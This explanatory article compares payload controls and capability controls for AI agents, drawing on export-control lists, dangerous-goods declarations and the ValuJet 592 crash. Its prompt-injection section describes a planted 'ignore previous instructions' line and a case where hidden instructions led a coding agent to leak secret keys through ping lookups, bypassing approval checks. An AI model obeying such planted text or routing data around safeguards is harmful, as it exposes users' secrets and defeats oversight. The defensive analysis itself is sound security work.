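# Restricting what an AI agent may carry and handle rather than what it can do

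## Payload controls and capability controls

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. Businesses use agents to order goods, pay bills, send messages and write code. Each of these jobs requires the agent to handle something that could do harm in the wrong place, such as a chemical, money, a customer's records or software. The deployer, meaning the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and sets its permissions, can limit that harm by taking away some of the agent's abilities and tools, or by leaving the tools in place and forbidding the agent to handle certain things with them.

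Export authorities, freight carriers and banks have for decades restricted what may be carried or handled. The use of this approach on AI agents is recent, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys a field whose papers date from 2024 to 2026. "Payload control" is a working term, because the approach as a whole has no settled name yet. Security staff call parts of it data-loss prevention or information-flow control, and compliance departments call parts of it screening.

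### Agents and tool calls

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that, with little or no human oversight, such a system plans, works through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and sometimes delegates to other agents.

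The model only produces output such as text. To act on the world, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to do something. Shaw (2026) explains in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* that a call names a tool and gives it arguments. Some calls also have a target, such as a web address or a file path. A call to a tool named "place order" might include a supplier, a catalogue number, a quantity and a delivery address. The supplier receives the order only when software outside the model executes the call.

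Most of the rules that matter here act in that gap. A deployer can also write a rule into the model's instructions, but then everything depends on the model's obedience, and Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, is blunt about this: "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." The alternative is a gateway: software outside the model that every tool call must pass through and that can stop it. (Shaw counts four places where such a check can sit, each with a different view of the call.)

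### Two kinds of rule

A payload is whatever an agent sends or obtains, such as data, money, code or an order for physical goods. A payload control is a rule that allows or forbids a transfer based on what the payload is, its amount, who receives it and what it is for. A capability control is a rule or design that removes an ability or tool from the agent, whatever the agent would have used it for.

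A quick way to tell a payload control from a capability control is to change what the agent is carrying. If an email goes out with one attachment but not with another, a payload control is blocking the second attachment. If a capability control has removed the agent's email tool, the agent can't send the email with any attachment.

Real systems tend to mix payload and capability controls. The policies in Shaw's system sort rules into six groups. One group lists the tools that a given role may use, which is capability control. Others limit the values of arguments or the destinations a call may reach, which comes close to payload control. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a framework with the same split, which decides whether to admit a tool to the agent's environment and, separately, whether to allow a particular use of it. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives an example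 in which a user with valid rights to a ticketing system asks an agent to create a ticket whose text contains a social security number. Checking the user's identity and the tool's name does not reveal the problem, but checking the content stops the ticket before it reaches the ticketing system.

The two kinds of control can overlap, though. Silverlock describes a finance agent that can report its results only through a tool that posts a few figures, in a fixed format with no free text, to one fixed channel. This limits the tool, so it counts as a capability control, but it restricts what the agent can send and to whom about as firmly as a payload rule would.

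The word "capability" has two meanings here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, which is the sense in "capability control". In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable credential that identifies an object, such as a file, and entitles its holder to use that object in stated ways. "Permission token" is a less confusing name for this credential.

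A permission token can encode either kind of rule, but a rule can be lost when the token is issued. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that amounts to "may send mail", which keeps the capability rule but omits the payload rule. The mail service accepts the credential as genuine and would deliver any document to anybody.

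### A purchasing agent at a contract laboratory

A fictitious laboratory that runs tests for outside clients puts one agent in charge of ordering reagents, paying suppliers, emailing data to partners and installing software. For each task, the laboratory could write a capability rule or a payload rule.

| Task | Rule | What it lets through | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order reagents | Capability: the agent can search catalogues but has no ordering tool | Searches, price comparisons, a draft basket for a member of staff | Every order, table salt included |
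| Order reagents | Payload: no order may contain a substance on the laboratory's control list | Salt, buffers, ethanol, and any dangerous substance missing from the list | A listed precursor of a chemical weapon, from any supplier |
| Pay suppliers | Capability: the agent has no access to the bank account | Matching invoices to deliveries | Every payment, including an overdue and genuine one |
| Pay suppliers | Payload: payments go only to registered supplier accounts, against an invoice, up to €5,000 a week in total | €400 to the usual solvent supplier | €400 to an unknown account; any payment that takes the week's total past €5,000 |
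| Email data | Capability: the agent can read mail and write drafts but cannot send | Drafts for a member of staff | Every outgoing message |
| Email data | Payload: a client's results go only to that client's named contacts | Client A's results to client A | The same file to client B |
| Install software | Capability: the agent has no installer and no command line | Work with the programs already on the machine | Every installation, including an urgent security fix |
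| Install software | Payload: the agent may install only packages whose digital fingerprint is on an approved list | An approved update to the instrument software | A malicious package with a nearly identical name |

Anyone can verify the capability rules by reading the agent's list of tools and permissions. Each payload rule depends on a further fact, such as whether a catalogue number refers to a listed precursor, whether an account belongs to the supplier, or whether a set of results belongs to client A. A person or system has to establish that fact each time and can get it wrong.

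The payload rules also differ in what they allow by default. The reagent rule lists what the agent may not buy and allows everything else, while the software rule allows the agent to install only what is listed. A dangerous new item that nobody has anticipated would therefore get past the reagent rule but not the software rule.

### The parts of a payload control

Suppose the agent tries to buy two litres of a liquid from a supplier it has not used before. The rule for this takes up one line in the table, but applying it involves several mechanisms, which operate roughly in this order.

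A payload control needs a list of restricted items, substances and parties. Governments publish such lists, and the laboratory can adopt one or write its own. The control also needs a declaration, which is the sender's statement of what the payload is and which later handlers rely on. For a purchase, this means the supplier's product description and the agent's statement of what the laboratory wants the liquid for. Declarations can be mistaken or false, so the gateway also needs a way to recognize what the payload is. The supplier may sell the liquid under a trade name that appears on no list, and it then takes chemical knowledge to classify the liquid, which means deciding which entry, if any, describes it.

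Data needs tracking too, because an agent rarely forwards a file unchanged. For example, it may read client A's results, summarise them, and paste two figures into a message. If the file has a label, a machine-readable mark of how secret or trustworthy it is, the label has to follow those two figures, or the rule will no longer cover them. The underlying principle, according to Zhou and Zhang, is that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

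The counterparty, whoever is on the other side of the transfer, also matters. Sending an ordinary reagent to a known university is a different transaction from sending it to a company under sanctions. Amounts matter too, and limiting them requires running totals. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent with permission to buy one item hands the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its limit, but together they buy two. A single agent can also buy two if it retries after a timeout when the first purchase had gone through.

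All of this determines whether an action is allowed, held for review, or blocked. The system in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) can return any of these three verdicts, and it holds an action by requiring human approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the option to hold an action as what separates control over actions from ordinary access control, since a lawful action can still be consequential enough to need human review. Shaw's system returns only allow or deny, though it can also order changes to a call, such as removing an access key from the arguments before the call is sent.

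The last issue is liability, or who is responsible when a restricted payload gets through or a wrongly held order ruins an experiment. This depends partly on law and partly on records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a check that intercepts an outgoing email, compares the draft with a data-handling policy, and writes a signed and timestamped record whether or not the email is sent. The paper also acknowledges that such systems often record the program that executed an action more reliably than they record the chain of delegation behind it, which an investigator would most want to see.

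### False alarms and misses

A payload check can wrongly stop a permitted payload (a false alarm) or wrongly let a restricted one through (a miss). Making the check stricter usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. Zhou and Zhang find that both errors can come from written descriptions of what a tool does. If a description lists effects the tool cannot produce, the check blocks permitted work, and if the description omits effects, the check overlooks violations.

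When restricted orders are rare, most of the orders a check stops can be harmless, even if it wrongly stops only a small share of permitted orders. In an invented example, the laboratory's agent places 1,000 orders a month, two of them for restricted substances, and the check wrongly stops 2% of permitted orders and misses 10% of restricted ones. Each month it stops about 20 harmless orders and, on average, 1.8 restricted ones. Only about one stop in twelve is correct, so the staff who review the stops will learn to expect harmless orders. A deployer who hears only that the check catches 90% of restricted orders won't know that most of its stops are mistakes.

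Error rates can also change with the wording of an action. Shaw cites ToolRosetta, a test that presents the same action to screening programs either as a code call or as a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. On one benchmark, four of five specialised screening programs had false-alarm rates 21 to 47 percentage points higher for the shell form, while the rates of frontier ones stayed stable.

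### Prompt injection

Agents can go wrong through deliberate attack as well as honest error. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack works because a language model does not enforce any boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Filters for known attack phrases do not help much, since an attacker can keep rephrasing, and David C doubts that there will ever be a complete fix.

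The laboratory's agent reads suppliers' quotations, partners' emails and software documentation all day, so it is badly exposed to such attacks. Their success rate varies a good deal. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful on average, and a more mechanical test counted 15.4%. By the AI judge's count, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against OpenAI's GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. Newer models have since overtaken all three and the rates will have changed, but a buyer could not have predicted that ordering from the models' general ability.

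*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, examines eleven real attacks. In one, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from a settings file and send them out with "ping", a command that normally just tests whether another computer is reachable. Ping first looks up the other computer's name on the internet, and the stolen data travelled inside that lookup. Anthropic had required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for ping. The paper attributes the attack both to the agent's capabilities, which included commands it did not need with no limit on their arguments, and to the lack of any control preventing secret data from flowing to a stranger.

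David C advises relying on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. This is especially relevant to payload checks, because it is tempting to use another language model to recognise a payload, and the position paper warns that hostile text can mislead that model too.

### The main reason for each

The case for capability control is that nobody has to judge a transfer the agent cannot make. Silverlock's plan reduces what the agent can do, which leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. However cleverly attackers word a request, they cannot get the agent to use a tool it doesn't have. Removing a tool also prevents harms that nobody thought to list.

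The argument for payload control is that the laboratory bought the agent to order, pay, send and install, and harmful transfers use the same tools as useful ones. Removing access also cannot protect information the agent legitimately needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a sandbox controls only whether the agent gets the data, and that another rule must control where the data goes next.

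## How export control lists define a restricted item

A payload rule needs a definition of what it restricts, and export authorities have decades of practice in writing such definitions. The United States controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these regulations, which apply to commodities, software and technology. "Technology" means roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, so an agent can export something by shipping a parcel or by emailing a drawing. Sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country can also be an export, and Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its scientists to classify their technology before they do so.

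### From the item to the licence

An exporter first determines whether the regulations cover the item. They cover nearly everything that is in the United States or of American origin, plus some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. They exclude most published information and software, and anything another agency controls exclusively, such as most weapons, which the State Department controls.

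If the regulations cover the item, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. BIS's *Classify your item* explains that the first character is a digit for the broad category, the second is a letter from A to E for the product group, and the last three digits identify the entry. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department created this entry in January 2025 for the weights of advanced AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work. It covered weights that developers kept private, if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Trump administration later dropped the rule.

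Many entries list several technical thresholds joined by "and" or "or", followed by exceptions, and use terms defined elsewhere in the regulations. An item falls under an entry only if it meets the required combination of thresholds and no exception applies.

A listed item may still be exported, subject to any licence requirement. Each entry gives reasons for control, such as chemical weapons or nuclear proliferation, and the exporter looks these up in a country chart to see whether the destination requires a licence. The same machine may need a licence for one country but not for another. Finally, the exporter considers who will receive the item and how they will use it, since either can create a licence requirement that the chart does not show.

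### Classifying a small pump

Suppose the contract laboratory is in the United States and wants its agent to send a spare pump to a partner abroad. The data sheet, invented for this example, describes a diaphragm pump for liquids with a maximum flow of 30 litres an hour, a 40-watt motor, and PTFE (the non-stick plastic) on every surface that touches the liquid.

The entry most likely to apply is 2B350, which covers equipment for making chemicals. Its paragraph on pumps includes those with multiple seals or no seal, if their maximum flow exceeds 0.6 cubic metres (600 litres) an hour and every surface that touches the chemical is made of a listed corrosion-resistant material. A diaphragm pump has no shaft seal, and PTFE belongs to a listed group of plastics. The laboratory's pump therefore meets every condition except the flow rate. Its maximum flow is a twentieth of the threshold, so entry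 2B350 does not cover it.

The pump may still fall under a different entry. Entry 2B999, for instance, covers industrial pumps built for motors of five horsepower (about 3,700 watts) or more. BIS's *Interactive Commerce Control List* warns users that they may need to review several entries to find the right one. The laboratory can call the pump unlisted only if no entry describes it.

A keyword search for "chemical pump" would have flagged this item, and a person who knew only that it was small and cheap would have approved it. Neither would have checked the flow rate and surface material, which determine whether 2B350 covers the pump. If it could move 700 litres an hour, it would be covered with PTFE surfaces but not with ordinary stainless steel ones.

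Exporters can often avoid this work. BIS lets them ask the manufacturer for the number, classify the item themselves, or request an official classification. Berkeley Lab prefers to get the number from the manufacturer and supplies a short email for requesting it, which an agent could send. Foreign and small suppliers may not know the number. A scientist who understands the item then works through the regulations with the compliance office.

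### Unlisted items and end use

The pump is designated EAR99, the label for items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list, according to eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. BIS notes that EAR99 items usually need no licence, but may need one if they are going to a prohibited or restricted user, use or destination. The laboratory can send its pump to a university in Canada without a licence, but not to a chemical weapons programme.

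End-use rules compensate for gaps in the list, but they are harder to apply because the agent can't read the buyer's intentions from a data sheet, as it can the flow rate. An agent that has correctly classified an item as EAR99 still doesn't know whether it may send the item.

These rules can also cover an item that the authorities have never listed. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic an "is-informed" letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Such a letter notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied partly on a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. That rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person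 anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic could not block only its foreign users at short notice, so it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners for Mythos 5, and Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions four days later. Although the rule depended on a fact about the recipient, it had much the same effect as a capability control would have had.

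### China's draft: deployment and access

The letter also treated using a model through an interface as an export. Mayer Brown points out that BIS took the opposite position in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, that industry has relied on those opinions, and that a bill before Congress would give BIS explicit power over remote access.

China's draft rules set roughly the same boundary as those older opinions. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft covers deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it excludes access through programming interfaces, websites, apps and online software services. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but not to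 answer that customer's questions from servers in China. Public consultation ran until 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until the rules are final.

The distinction is sensible because a customer who uses an interface receives outputs while the operator keeps the model. The operator can refuse a request or close the account, which is impossible once the customer has a copy. But the commerce ministry also said that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as the automatic generation of malicious software, and a foreign user might attempt that through an interface too. A similar problem arises when a deployer forbids an agent to send out a confidential database but lets it answer strangers' questions about the contents.

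The draft divides technologies into prohibited and restricted ones. The prohibited ones include the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, gives the thresholds for the restricted ones. The core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ operations of computation, at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Agents have separate thresholds, one of which covers agents that support at least 200 outside tools, pick the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeed at least 90% of the time when combining three or more.

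### What a list can and cannot test

A control list works best when its criteria can be measured, as the parameter count can. The developer knows the number before exporting anything, an official can check it afterwards, and the two should agree. The same is true of the pump's flow rate. If a payload rule consists of such tests and the data are accurate, ordinary software can apply it, and persuasive text in an email will not change the result.

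The ranking condition is a much weaker test. Organisations rank models differently, and an unchanged model can drop out of the top ten because competitors released better ones. The agent thresholds have a related problem, because a 90% success rate means little until someone specifies the tasks. Still, these conditions probably track what the government cares about more closely than a parameter count does.

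Sharp thresholds also exclude items just below them. A PTFE pump that moves 590 litres an hour falls outside 2B350, and a buyer who needs more flow can run two. 荣 notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the two-trillion threshold, although its ranking would have brought it under the draft if DeepSeek had not published the weights.

The draft exempts technology that is already public. Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 both exceed two trillion parameters, but only ERNIE 5.0 remains subject to control, because its developer has kept it closed. The exemption makes sense for an export authority, which can't recall a file that anyone can download. It may not suit a deployer, since published malware does as much damage as unpublished malware when an agent installs it.

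Lists also lag behind new products, because officials have to know what a product is before they can describe it. BIS has a holding category, 0Y521, for items that don't yet have a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use this category for AI models once the agency has worked out which technical parameters matter.

### Language models as classifiers

The agent could read the list itself. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that general-purpose models often make mistakes when they are simply given the legislation, the lists and a product description. They misapply nested conditions and exceptions, so they flag some unrestricted items and miss some restricted ones. The paper cites a German information day on export control for this and gives no error rates.

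*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, a 2025 British study by Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on descriptions of 50 research projects. One compliance officer marked whether each project should be subject to export control. The researchers gathered over 1,400 answers from the two models, which newer ones have long since overtaken. GPT-4o averaged 73.5% accuracy without the UK control list and 73.0% with it. A step-by-step questionnaire based on the university's own procedure raised accuracy to 86.0% for GPT-4o and 83.7% for Llama.

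The published percentages fit a test of 43 projects, 16 of them controlled. If that is right, answering "no" every time would have scored 63%, and the models' final scores differed by one project. With the questionnaire, GPT-4o would have missed two controlled projects and wrongly flagged four others. The researchers developed the questionnaire after studying errors on the same projects, which may have inflated the result.

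In one part of the experiment, the researchers added a Saudi university to a project's list of partners, and both models changed their answer from "no" to "yes". Adding a Dutch university made no difference. A new partner can legitimately change whether a transfer needs a licence. But in their explanations, the models also reclassified the technology as dual-use, and the recipient's identity can't change what an item is. This mistake would be easier to spot if an agent classified the item and decided whether the transfer needs a licence in separate steps, and recorded each answer.

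*Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a small test that is the most direct trial of a recent model. In 2026, IAPS gave Claude Opus 4.8 some example questions and one tool for looking up federal regulations. The model recognised an Nvidia accelerator board from a picture alone, identified a chip-making machine from its name despite the researcher's typing error, and combined the control list with definitions from elsewhere in the regulations. However, it sometimes relied on hints, noting in one answer that the figures in the description matched an entry's thresholds. IAPS reports no accuracy rate and calls for tests with real data sheets full of irrelevant detail.

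No public benchmark appears to score current models on assigning ECCNs. The closest is the Legal Agent Benchmark from the legal software company Harvey. In one of its public tasks, *Compare Product Specifications Against Commerce Control List for Export Classification Memorandum*, the agent writes a memo based on a purchase order, data sheets, preliminary classifications, end-use certificates and extracts from the list. It passes only if the memo meets all 40 grading criteria.

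In May 2026, the best model passed 7.1% of Harvey's private tasks, which span many kinds of legal work (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*). By 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 27.1% (Vals AI, 2026, *HLAB-Vals-1.1*), though changes to the tasks and software account for some of the difference. The same model met 96.3% of individual criteria. If errors were independent, it would have a 22% chance of meeting all 40 criteria in the export task. A strong agent's memo may therefore be almost entirely right and still contain a mistake that somebody has to find.

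### Does reviewing a classification save work?

IAPS argues that using a model to classify items saves no labour if a person has to review its answers. It says that no classification error is acceptable, so a person must check the model's answer unless the model makes no mistakes, and that checking takes as much effort as classifying. On this view, a model is useful only if it is at least as reliable as a human licensing officer. IAPS does not measure how much effort either task takes.

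A model's classification is hardest to check when the answer is "unlisted". To confirm that a pump is EAR99, a reviewer has to rule out every entry that might describe it, which is most of the work of classifying it. Checking is easier when the model names an entry, quotes the relevant paragraph and points to the matching lines of the data sheet, because the reviewer can then compare a few numbers and look for exceptions. Suppose that classifying an item or confirming that it is unlisted takes an hour, and confirming a cited entry takes 15 minutes. If a fifth of the items are listed, review takes 51 minutes on average, only 15% less than classifying them from scratch. If half are listed, it takes over a third less time.

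PNNL, a US national laboratory, is developing a tool that proposes a set of ECCNs for an export control professional to consider. This could shorten the search a good deal, but only if the right entry is nearly always among the candidates, because reviewers who have to look for entries the tool left out would save little time. PNNL's description of the tool gives no accuracy figures.

Another way to save labour is to review only some of the answers. On the reconstructed figures from the British experiment, GPT-4o flagged 18 projects and cleared 25. An officer who checked only the flagged projects would have done less than half the work and corrected all four false alarms, but would not have caught the two projects that GPT-4o wrongly cleared. Smith and colleagues describe tools in which researchers answer a series of questions and the relevant cases go to compliance staff. These tools carry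 the same risk for the cases they clear.

IAPS's standard of zero errors is also stricter than its conclusion, since human officers make mistakes too. If matching a human officer is good enough, staff could recheck a random sample of the model's answers instead of all of them. But that requires knowing the error rates of both the model and the officers, and the British experiment couldn't measure the officers' rate because it treated a single officer's answers as correct. A model that saves no labour can still be useful as a second opinion on a classification a person has already made.

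The effort of checking matters less for the laboratory's agent than for BIS, because a laboratory handles many of the same products repeatedly. Staff can verify each product's ECCN once and store it in a table. The gateway looks up the model number for every shipment and holds any item that isn't in the table. BIS warns that ECCNs can change, so staff have to recheck the table from time to time. The destination, recipient and intended use still need checking for each shipment.

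## Declarations, and who answers when they are wrong

Once the laboratory has classified its pump, the couriers and customs officers who handle it next rely on the laboratory's declaration instead of classifying it again. Dangerous-goods transport depends heavily on such declarations because carriers can't open every box. The FAA's *Hazmat Highlights* (2026), a newsletter from the US aviation regulator, says that the United Nations' model rules for dangerous goods affect more than 2.3 million shipments a day in the United States.

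### What the shipper declares and the carrier checks

The model rules sort dangerous goods into nine hazard classes, such as explosives (class 1), flammable liquids (class 3) and a miscellaneous group that includes lithium batteries (class 9). Each substance or type of article also has a four-digit UN number. American law adopts this system in parts 171 to 173 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 173 defines the classes, and a table in part 172 lists each entry's official name, number, labels, packaging and quantity limits for aircraft. For air transport worldwide, the Irish Aviation Authority points to Annex 18 of the Chicago Convention and the more detailed Technical Instructions that supplement it.

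Suppose the laboratory sends a partner two litres of acetone. The laboratory is the shipper, or "offeror" in American rules. It finds acetone in the table, packs it in permitted packaging, marks and labels the box, and writes "UN1090, Acetone, 3, II" on a shipping paper, where 3 is the hazard class and II means medium danger. The description may not contain unauthorised codes or abbreviations, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Someone then certifies that the goods are "fully and accurately described above by the proper shipping name", one of the wordings in J. J. Keller's *When is a shipper's certification required*.

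Declaring too much is also illegal. The eCFR's *§ 171.2 General requirements* forbids marking a package as containing a hazardous material when it doesn't. If shippers could put a flame symbol on everything as a precaution, handlers would soon ignore it.

The carrier then checks the shipment, usually with a checklist. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 175.30 Inspecting shipments* (2014) requires an aircraft operator to ensure that the material is allowed on the aircraft in that quantity, that a shipping paper describes and certifies it, and that the package has the right marks and labels. If something doesn't match, the operator refuses the package. Compliance Training Online's course *Aviation* tells carriers' staff not to open packages or test the contents.

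These checks find many mistakes. CNS's *Air Cargo Focus* (2026) reports figures from an automated checking tool that the airline association IATA sells. Over two years, 4.5% of checks failed (22,886 of 506,592). Packaging problems caused 51% of the failures and documentation problems 44%. Missing or incorrect package marks alone caused about a quarter. But the tool compares a dangerous-goods declaration with the rules, so it cannot detect a box of fireworks that the sender has described as books.

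People who classify, pack or accept dangerous goods, or sign the declarations for them, need training, which American rules require them to repeat at least every three years. In March 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed a $97,750 fine against Devinaire Industries, alleging that untrained employees had accepted radioactive drugs for two flights. A deployer could similarly test an agent on past shipments before letting it sign anything, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

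The system is weakest when the shipper declares nothing. PHMSA (2025), the agency that writes the American rules, confirmed in a letter that the duty to certify applies to people who offer hazardous materials. Ordinary freight doesn't need the certificate, so an undeclared dangerous box looks like a harmless one.

### ValuJet flight 592

On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the federal investigators' report, traced the fire to five boxes of chemical oxygen generators in the forward hold. These canisters supply passengers' oxygen masks in an emergency. The reaction that produces the oxygen also heats the shell to 450–500°F (about 230–260°C), according to the FAA's later summary, *McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32*. The generators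 in the boxes were past their expiry date, but most could still go off.

SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed about 144 generators from two other ValuJet aircraft. The work card called for a safety cap on each unspent generator. SabreTech had no caps, but its mechanics signed the card anyway. An inspector who knew about the missing caps also signed, after a colleague assured him that the stores department would take care of it. One mechanic carried three of the boxes to the shipping area and told nobody there what was in them.

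A few days later a manager ordered staff to tidy the area before a potential customer's visit, and a stock clerk offered to pack the boxes and send them to ValuJet in Atlanta. The clerk didn't know what the canisters were. He saw their green tags and assumed that green meant empty, without reading the reason for removal. He asked a colleague to write "Oxygen Canisters - Empty" on the shipping ticket. The colleague, who saw only sealed boxes, shortened "Oxygen" to "Oxy" and put "Empty" in quotation marks.

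ValuJet was not authorised to carry hazardous materials and had trained its lead loader and pilots to reject boxes with hazard labels, but these boxes had none. The loader in the hold heard a clink and felt objects moving inside one of them. The NTSB still concluded that accepting the shipment was "not unreasonable" given the information available. It named three probable causes: SabreTech's failure to prepare, package and identify the generators properly, ValuJet's poor oversight of its maintenance programme, and the FAA's failure to require smoke detection and fire suppression in that type of hold.

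SabreTech's staff made false statements about the caps, but the word "Empty" seems to have been an honest guess. The people who knew about the danger didn't pass it on, and the clerk guessed from the colour of a tag. Everyone after him had a tidy document and little reason to doubt it. A chain of agents could easily make the same mistake. If a form requires an agent to state the contents, the agent may infer them from a file name, and the next agent will receive the inference as a fact. The form should therefore accept "unknown" as an answer, and the gateway should hold any payload marked that way.

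Smoke detectors work even when the shipping ticket is wrong. The NTSB recommended them for these holds in 1988, but in 1993 the FAA declined to require them because it judged the cost greater than the benefit. The NTSB concluded that flight 592 would probably not have crashed with detection and extinguishing equipment, and after the accident the FAA abolished that class of hold. Similarly, the laboratory's weekly payment limit of €5,000 caps the loss if the agent believes a false invoice, though it does not help expose one.

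### Undeclared and misdeclared goods today

About 1,500 American transport incidents a year involve undeclared hazardous materials, according to an undated fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Transportation. That is a small number compared with 2.3 million shipments a day, but the count excludes undeclared packages that arrived without incident. In Ireland, about 160 of the 355 dangerous goods reports in 2025 concerned hidden, undeclared or misdeclared goods, including batteries in passengers' bags (Foxe, 2026, *More than 350 dangerous goods reported to Irish Aviation Authority in 2025*).

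In sea freight, Schuler (2026), in *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies*, reports that authorities in seven countries inspected 93,079 containers and similar units in 2025 and found deficiencies in 9,645, or 10.36%. The deficiencies include poor packing and loose cargo, and the figure covers only the units that those countries inspected and reported, so it isn't the share of all containers with false declarations. Still, it's hard to reconcile with declarations being nearly always right.

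Many wrong declarations come from senders who don't know the rules. UL Standards & Engagement's *40% rise in lithium-ion battery incidents in air cargo in five years* draws on interviews and focus groups across the battery supply chain. It found that small shippers often lack expertise and rely on the carrier to catch their errors, while each later handler relies on the previous one. It describes the result as trust combined with "plausible deniability".

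The shipping industry has responded by inspecting selected boxes. In a programme that Schuler describes, software scans bookings for keywords, trade patterns and other signs of risk, and carriers review the suspicious bookings and inspect some of the shipments. The authorities also fine shippers. FreightWaves' *FAA fines firms for unsafe lithium-ion battery shipments on cargo jets* reports a $170,000 penalty against Mobile Sentrix for giving FedEx undeclared phone batteries four times.

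### Which agent is the shipper?

Suppose one of the laboratory's agents summarises client A's results, a second turns the summary into a report, and a third emails it. The laboratory could decide which of them has to declare the contents by borrowing the American test, which depends on what each party does. PHMSA defines an offeror as anyone who performs, or is responsible for performing, the required preparation, or who makes the material available to a carrier. A shipment can have several offerors, each responsible for its own part. The definition proposed in a 2005 rulemaking notice on govinfo, the federal documents site, excluded carriers that only pass goods on to another carrier.

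By this test, the summarising agent is a shipper. It creates a new payload, and it may be the only agent that has seen the original results. The second agent is also a shipper if it changes the content. The third is a carrier if it forwards the report unaltered, but if it shortens the text or adds a table, it becomes a shipper and must make a new declaration. Software can enforce this by comparing the file that went into an agent with the one that came out.

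An agent might also sign for another agent's work. PHMSA considered a similar case, in which a company called C&N acted for a manufacturer and signed the certification itself. The agency said this made C&N an offeror, responsible for certifying. The signer needs "direct knowledge" that the goods are properly classified and packed, but the manufacturer's word counts as direct knowledge unless the signer knows, or a reasonable person would know, that it's wrong. C&N therefore doesn't have to reopen the boxes, but a second signature may add no evidence about the contents.

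Legally, none of these agents is a shipper, because software isn't a person. If the laboratory runs all three, it is the shipper throughout, and the roles only help it assign checks and trace mistakes. The roles matter more when the agents belong to different companies. When the laboratory orders a reagent, for instance, the supplier's agent can declare what the liquid is and the laboratory's agent can declare its purpose, but neither can vouch for the other's statement.

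### What a signature can and can't prove

A federal statute on freight containers is a useful model for a machine-readable declaration. The statute, as published on govinfo, requires a certificate with five items and lets carriers copy those items into an electronic record for the next carrier. The table adapts the five items to the summary of client A's results and adds a sixth.

| Container certificate | Agent's declaration | Can the receiving agent check it? |
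|---|---|---|
| Container number | Digital fingerprint of the file | Yes, by recalculating it |
| Gross weight | File size and number of records | Yes, by measuring and counting |
| Reasonable description | "Client A's test results, confidential", plus who classified the file and under which version of the rules | Only by examining the contents |
| Certifying party | The agent's identifier and the laboratory's name | Yes, from the signature |
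| Date | Time of signing and expiry | Partly, since the signer supplies the time |
| No equivalent | Permitted recipients and purpose | The recipient often, the purpose rarely |

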